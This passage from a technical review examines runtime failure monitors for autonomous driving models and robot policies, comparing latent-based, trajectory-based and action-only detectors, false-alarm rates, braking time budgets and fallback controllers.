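Different training data can help. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* also used its crash-trained model to choose between two trajectories, and compared its choices with Vista's. In six trials with a real van, a pedestrian dummy crossed the road. Once the dummy had begun to cross, the new model chose braking at all 30 decision points and Vista at nine. Before the crossing, the new model braked unnecessarily at three of 30 points and Vista at none. Although the van drove slowly and a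 human remained in control, this is better evidence than the dashcam test, because neither model had trained on these scenes and the planned paths could not reveal a crash that had not happened.

False alarms would still be a problem. The new model showed a false collision in four of the 50 safe dashcam clips (8%), so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%. If one situation in 1,000 were about to end in a crash, then with a recall of 86% and a false-alarm rate of 8%, about 1% of alarms would be correct. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the upper end of the nuScenes results, about 8% would be correct. The 86% recall also applies only half a second before impact, when hard braking can cut the car's speed by roughly 14 km/h but often cannot prevent the crash.

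This world model is too slow for use in a car, taking about 23 seconds to generate 25 frames. It also uses only a front camera, so it cannot warn of a vehicle approaching from the side. Its developers suggest adding more cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Lidar could detect a pedestrian who is too dark for a camera to see, but neither lidar nor a second forecast from the same viewpoint would reveal a child behind a parked van.

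## What these monitors add to a check of the planned trajectory, and what they cost

Every driving model outputs a planned trajectory, and every car measures its own speed and turning. A monitor that uses only these needs neither a predicted scene nor access to the model's internal vectors. A sceptic would say that it may already catch most of the failures that more elaborate monitors catch.

A detector that reads latents may be recovering information that the speed and trajectory already contain, because difficult situations can also affect the plan. For example, a car that enters a sharp bend too fast is more likely to go wrong, and a plan that swerves may be a sign of a scene the model handles badly.

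### Testing what latents add

Advani and colleagues tested this on VAD, a planner that turns camera images into a three-second trajectory, using the nuScenes recordings. They trained small networks to predict whether a plan would fail. One network received 512 numbers from VAD's internal planning features, and another received only 24: nine for the car's own motion, three for the driving command and 12 for the coordinates of six planned positions.

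Comparing these two networks shows which source predicts failures better, but not whether the latents contain anything new. For that, Advani and colleagues trained the 24-number baseline again with the latents added, and scored both versions on the same drives:

added value = AUROC(baseline + latents) − AUROC(baseline)

| What counts as a failure | Latents alone | Trajectory, car's motion and command | Both |
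|---|---|---|---|
| Average trajectory error above 2 m | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| The same error, or a collision that the human driver's path avoids | 0.844 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| More than 1 m to the side of the human driver's path after 3 s | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Final heading more than 10° off | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Contact with the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| Less than 1 m from another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | Not reported |

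The latents predicted failures well on their own, but adding them to the baseline never produced a statistically clear gain, and AUROC fell slightly in four of the five comparisons. Extra information cannot make an ideal monitor worse, so the network probably overfit to chance patterns in the 512 added inputs.

Whether the latents appear to add value depends on the baseline. For the failures that include collisions, the latents scored 0.844, higher than the car's motion and command (0.753) or the trajectory and command (0.815). Only the combination of all three inputs beat the latents. Cheng and colleagues don't compare LSRE with a monitor trained on the car's motion and trajectory, so it's unclear how much of LSRE's performance requires latents.

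Using trajectory error as the measure could favor a baseline monitor that receives the plan, because the error is the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path, and the monitor already has one of the two. Advani and colleagues therefore included boundary contact and distance to other road users, which depend on a map and on positions that the baseline never receives. The latents did not clearly help with these measures either.

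Results were similar for LaneSegNet, a network that draws the surrounding lanes from camera images. Here a failure was an average error of more than 0.5 m in the lanes that the network had matched to real ones. Latents alone scored 0.780, the drawn lanes alone 0.825, and both together 0.811. Adding latents to the drawn lanes therefore changed the score by −0.014 (95% confidence interval −0.035 to +0.008). When the training was repeated with five random starting points, the average change was +0.006 (interval −0.016 to +0.027). A large gain is therefore unlikely, but a small one remains possible. The test excluded lanes that LaneSegNet missed or drew where none existed, and its latents might be more useful for detecting those errors.

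### Turns and other road users

The high scores in the audit are weaker evidence for trajectory checks than they appear. Heading errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns, so a monitor can score well just by recognising a turn. In a made-up set of 900 straight drives with no failures and 100 turns of which half fail, a monitor that only detected turns would have an AUROC of 0.97, even though it could not tell which turns fail.

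This seems to be much of what happened. The driving command alone predicted heading errors with an AUROC of 0.795, and on strongly curved paths every monitor was close to chance. More than half of the plans on such paths failed on sideways error, for which the best AUROC was about 0.70. Neither the latents nor the trajectory helped much in judging plans on these paths, which most needed checking.

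Distance to other road users was also hard to predict, with AUROCs of about 0.70 from either source. Predicted scenes have the best chance of adding information here, because the planned trajectory doesn't include other road users' movements. LCDrive's latent tokens are meant to forecast those movements and may represent them more directly than VAD's planning features do, so the audit doesn't rule out a gain from predicted scenes.

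Advani and colleagues also tested only two models, used simple detectors, and scored plans against recordings instead of letting the car drive. They note that a planner can do well on nuScenes using only the car's own motion, which makes a baseline that uses this motion unusually strong. The baseline might do worse in more eventful traffic.

A fair test of a predicted scene would start with a baseline that includes the trajectory, the car's motion and the current positions of other road users, since most trajectory checks in a real car would have this information. Researchers would then add the forecast and measure how much the results change for near-collisions, reporting turns separately. In *Jev with Foresight*, the learned forecast outperformed simple physics, which suggests that adding a forecast would help, but that test used recorded positions.

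### Monitors that read only actions

An even simpler monitor uses only the commands a model sends. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) tested one on three robot policies in simulation. VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy pushed a block into place, and ACT passed a cube between two arms. The monitor took less than 13 microseconds per step and required no training on failures. The table gives its AUROC for predicting failed attempts.

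| Signal | VQ-BeT | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the movement reverses direction | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Jerkiness | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Violations of a speed limit | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

Frequent reversals suggest that the robot is going back and forth instead of making progress. Speed limits, which Gupta describes as the most common safety check in this kind of software, predicted failure poorly. For Diffusion Policy, successful attempts had slightly more violations, probably because they involved larger and more confident movements.

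Gupta calls the reversal rate a universal predictor, but three policies and 150 attempts are limited evidence for such a broad claim. The rate also covers each attempt as a whole, so it may describe a robot that is already stuck rather than give early warning. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) reports a severe version of this problem on simulated robot arms. All 262 failures in its tests ended when time ran out, so a count of elapsed steps had a perfect AUROC of 1.0. For a monitor that measured the time since the arm last moved, AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when only the early part of each attempt was scored.

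For a car, reversals might correspond to plans that alternate between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. But Gupta acknowledges that no monitor of actions can detect a valid movement towards the wrong target. A smooth lane change looks the same whether the next lane is empty or occupied.

*VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes a robot monitor that can flag unfamiliar latents even when the movements look smooth. The monitor also checks whether successive blocks of actions agree, and raises an alarm if either check fails. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Bhatt, Scheutz and Topcu, 2026) reports up to 30% more early detection than the best competing learned detector at the same false-alarm rate. Its detector also predicts the type of failure, which could help a fallback system select its response. However, this comparison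 with another detector doesn't show whether adding latents to a baseline improves it.

### False alarms per hour

A monitor that checks ten frames a second checks 36,000 an hour. At LSRE's filtered false-alarm rate of 0.98%, it would flag about 350 safe frames an hour. Flagged frames tend to cluster, so there would be fewer separate alarms, about 35 an hour if each lasted one second or about seven if each lasted five seconds.

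Precision then depends on how often the driving model fails. If F is the number of failures per hour, r is recall and A is the number of false alarms per hour,

precision = rF / (rF + A)

The table assumes a recall of 90% and two hypothetical failure frequencies.

| False alarms | Precision with one failure per 10 hours | Precision with one failure per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 35 per hour | 0.26% | 0.003% |
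| 7 per hour | 1.3% | 0.013% |
| 1 per 10 hours | 47% | 0.9% |

As the driving model improves, the same monitor's precision gets worse. If the model fails once per 1,000 hours, even a monitor that raises one false alarm every ten hours will have more than 99% of its alarms be false. This is also true of trajectory checks, so a more elaborate monitor has to offer better recall at the same number of false alarms, or fewer false alarms at the same recall.

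### The time left to brake

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) when a hazard becomes detectable 40 m ahead. If the monitor takes t seconds to raise the alarm, the car has to brake at

a = 13.9² / (2 × (40 − 13.9t))

to stop in time. The table ignores the delay of the brakes themselves and uses delays that researchers measured on different computers.

| Monitor | Delay | Distance travelled | Braking needed |
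|---|---|---|---|
| REDriver's traffic-rule check | under 0.0025 s | 0.03 m | 2.4 m/s² |
| LSRE | 0.009 s | 0.1 m | 2.4 m/s² |
| ProbGuard's traffic-rule check | 0.1 s | 1.4 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| *Foresight*, including its world model | 0.18 s | 2.6 m | 2.6 m/s² |
| Vision-language model in LSRE's test | 2.9 s | 41 m | Too late |
| Text-trace monitor with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.75 s | 52 m | Too late |

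The differences between the faster monitors hardly matter here. At ten checks a second, waiting for two alarms in a row would add more delay than the whole LSRE calculation. The two slowest monitors, both timed over a network connection, are too slow to help, but the fastest text-trace judge that Yu and colleagues tested would leave almost as much room to brake as LSRE.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) also criticises vision-language monitors for tending to recognise a failure only once it has fully developed. Giving them predicted frames is meant to solve this. If a forecast shows the hazard four seconds before the car would reach it, the car is still 56 m away. If the alarm comes 2.9 seconds later, the car has about 15 m left and has to brake at 6.4 m/s², which is hard but possible on a dry road. With a forecast of only two seconds, the car would reach the hazard before the alarm.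 Generating a readable frame also takes time, about 0.6 seconds for AR-WAM.

### Switching to a fallback

An alarm prevents a crash only if the response to it works. Many systems use a Simplex architecture, which pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simpler, trusted one. A decision module lets the capable controller drive until it breaks a safety condition, then gives control to the simpler one.

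Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Scene Narration*, built such a switch for LMDrive, a driving model that takes camera images, lidar and text. Their main subject is a way of rewriting the text, for example by linking "turn left" to a pedestrian who is crossing. But they also tested a monitor that checks whether the planned trajectory fits the route command. If the last planned point is x metres to the side and y metres ahead, its angle is

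θ = arctan(x / y)

with left as negative. When the command is to turn left and the car has not yet entered the junction, the angle has to be below −20°. A point 10 m ahead and 5 m to the left has an angle of −27° and passes. A point 10 m ahead and 2 m to the left has an angle of −11° and raises an alarm. The check stops inside the junction, because the car has already turned and its remaining path looks straight from there. A second rule raises an alarm if the car applies the throttle but hardly moves for 1.5 seconds.

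After an alarm, a rule-based driver from the CARLA simulator takes over for at least a second. It drives 40% more slowly, keeps a distance of 5 m and does not change lanes. It also receives the true positions of all road users, which no real fallback would have. LMDrive regains control once its plan meets the conditions again.

Li and colleagues measured the effect with CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and other violations. They tested the original LMDrive and a version trained further on ranked driving decisions. For comparison, they also tested a simpler monitor that brakes whenever a collision is less than two seconds away.

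| Driving model | Monitor | Score without monitor | Score with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Direction check | 32.5 | 34.1 |
| Extra training | Direction check | 32.5 | 33.2 |
| Extra training and rewritten text | Direction check | 40.5 | 35.7 |
| Extra training | Braking | 32.5 | 22.0 |

The direction check never triggered the fallback in the 96 logged runs. This is odd, because the rule as written should raise an alarm whenever a turn command arrives while the car is still driving straight towards the junction. Whatever the reason, the results don't show whether switching to the fallback helps.

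The drop from 40.5 to 35.7 must therefore have another cause. Li and colleagues blame a limit on steering and throttle that their software applied with or without an alarm. The rewritten text led the model to steer sharply around hazards, and the limit cut these manoeuvres short. This explanation is reasonable, but they did not test the system without the limit, and the confidence intervals of the two scores overlap slightly. Gupta also limited robot movements, and success rates fell by one to six percentage points, although none of the three drops was statistically significant.

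The braking monitor clearly made the driving worse. It raised so many false alarms that the car kept stopping and restarting until the simulator ended the run. The car completed less of its route (34% instead of 45%) and received heavier penalties for violations.

A better fallback can have the opposite effect. *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) monitored three driving models in CARLA, including VAD. Its monitor uses simple physics to project the movement of the car and nearby road users three seconds ahead, and enlarges each road user's outline to allow for errors. The fallback takes over only after several recent checks have found a hazard, and returns control after a run of consecutive safe checks. It adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead and can steer around obstacles instead of just stopping.

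ARGUS raised driving scores by 150% on average and prevented 64% of violations. This is the best evidence here that acting on alarms can help, and it came from checking the trajectory against the surroundings, without a world model. The three driving models it was tested on are fairly old, so a rule-based fallback had plenty of room to improve on them. Its takeovers had an F3 score of 0.899, but that measure weights recall far more than precision, so precision could be as low as 47%.

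How far a monitor looks ahead also affects the number of takeovers. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a monitor that looked only one or two steps ahead triggered the fallback often, and still too late. Longer horizons could make the monitor more cautious, and four steps was the best compromise.

Even a good fallback may have no acceptable trajectory available. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a driving system that checks every recovery trajectory before using it and brakes if none passes. The braking does not have to pass the check, so it lacks the same assurance. It may be the more dangerous choice on a motorway with a lorry close behind.

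### When an alarm is worth acting on

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated how many false alarms a robot monitor can afford. They saved the state of the simulator at regular intervals, then restarted from those points and tried different responses. If p is the share of attempts that fail, acting on alarms pays only while the false-alarm rate is below

f* = p / (1 − p) × (average cost saved per failure) / (cost of a false alarm)

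In one test, 13.7% of attempts failed, or 0.159 failures per successful attempt. Stopping failures early saved an average of 0.079 resets per failure, while each false alarm added 1.24 resets, including the new attempt. The monitor would therefore have saved resets overall only if it raised false alarms on less than about 1% of successful attempts (0.159 × 0.079 / 1.24). Its actual rate was 7.25%, so the robot would have done better without it. Even for a detector that recognised every failure immediately, the limit would have been only 2.0% to 3.3%.

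On the two main tests, none of the monitors was clearly better than never intervening, although most had passed the usual checks of detection and timing. One monitor did reduce costs in some tests with a deliberately weakened robot, which failed more often.

These limits don't transfer directly to cars. The robots' failures only wasted time, so catching one early saved little, whereas preventing a crash saves a great deal. For a car, acting on alarms pays when

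r × F × B > A

where B is the benefit of preventing one failure divided by the cost of one unnecessary intervention. With 35 false alarms an hour, one failure per 1,000 hours and a recall of 90%, B has to exceed about 39,000, assuming that the fallback always works. A fatal crash may well be that much worse than a brief slowdown, so a precision of 0.003% does not by itself make a monitor useless. But if more than one in 39,000 unnecessary interventions caused an equally bad crash, the monitor would cause more crashes than it prevented.

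The choice of response can therefore matter as much as the detector. In one of the robot tests, 14 of 66 failed attempts contained a point from which continuing had a good chance of success. When a short scripted recovery movement was added as an alternative to continuing, the number of attempts with such a point rose to 34. With the weakened robot, however, the same movement recovered fewer attempts than continuing did.

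Engineers can also set the alarm threshold according to what an alarm triggers. When Yu and colleagues made their lane-aware monitor raise an alarm only at the lowest consistency score, 77% to 88% of its alarms were correct, depending on the judge, but it caught only 27% to 42% of mismatches. They suggest this setting for disruptive responses such as a fallback manoeuvre. The most lenient setting caught at least 88% of mismatches, but more than half of its alarms were false, so they recommend it only for responses that cause little disruption, such as saving the plan for later review.
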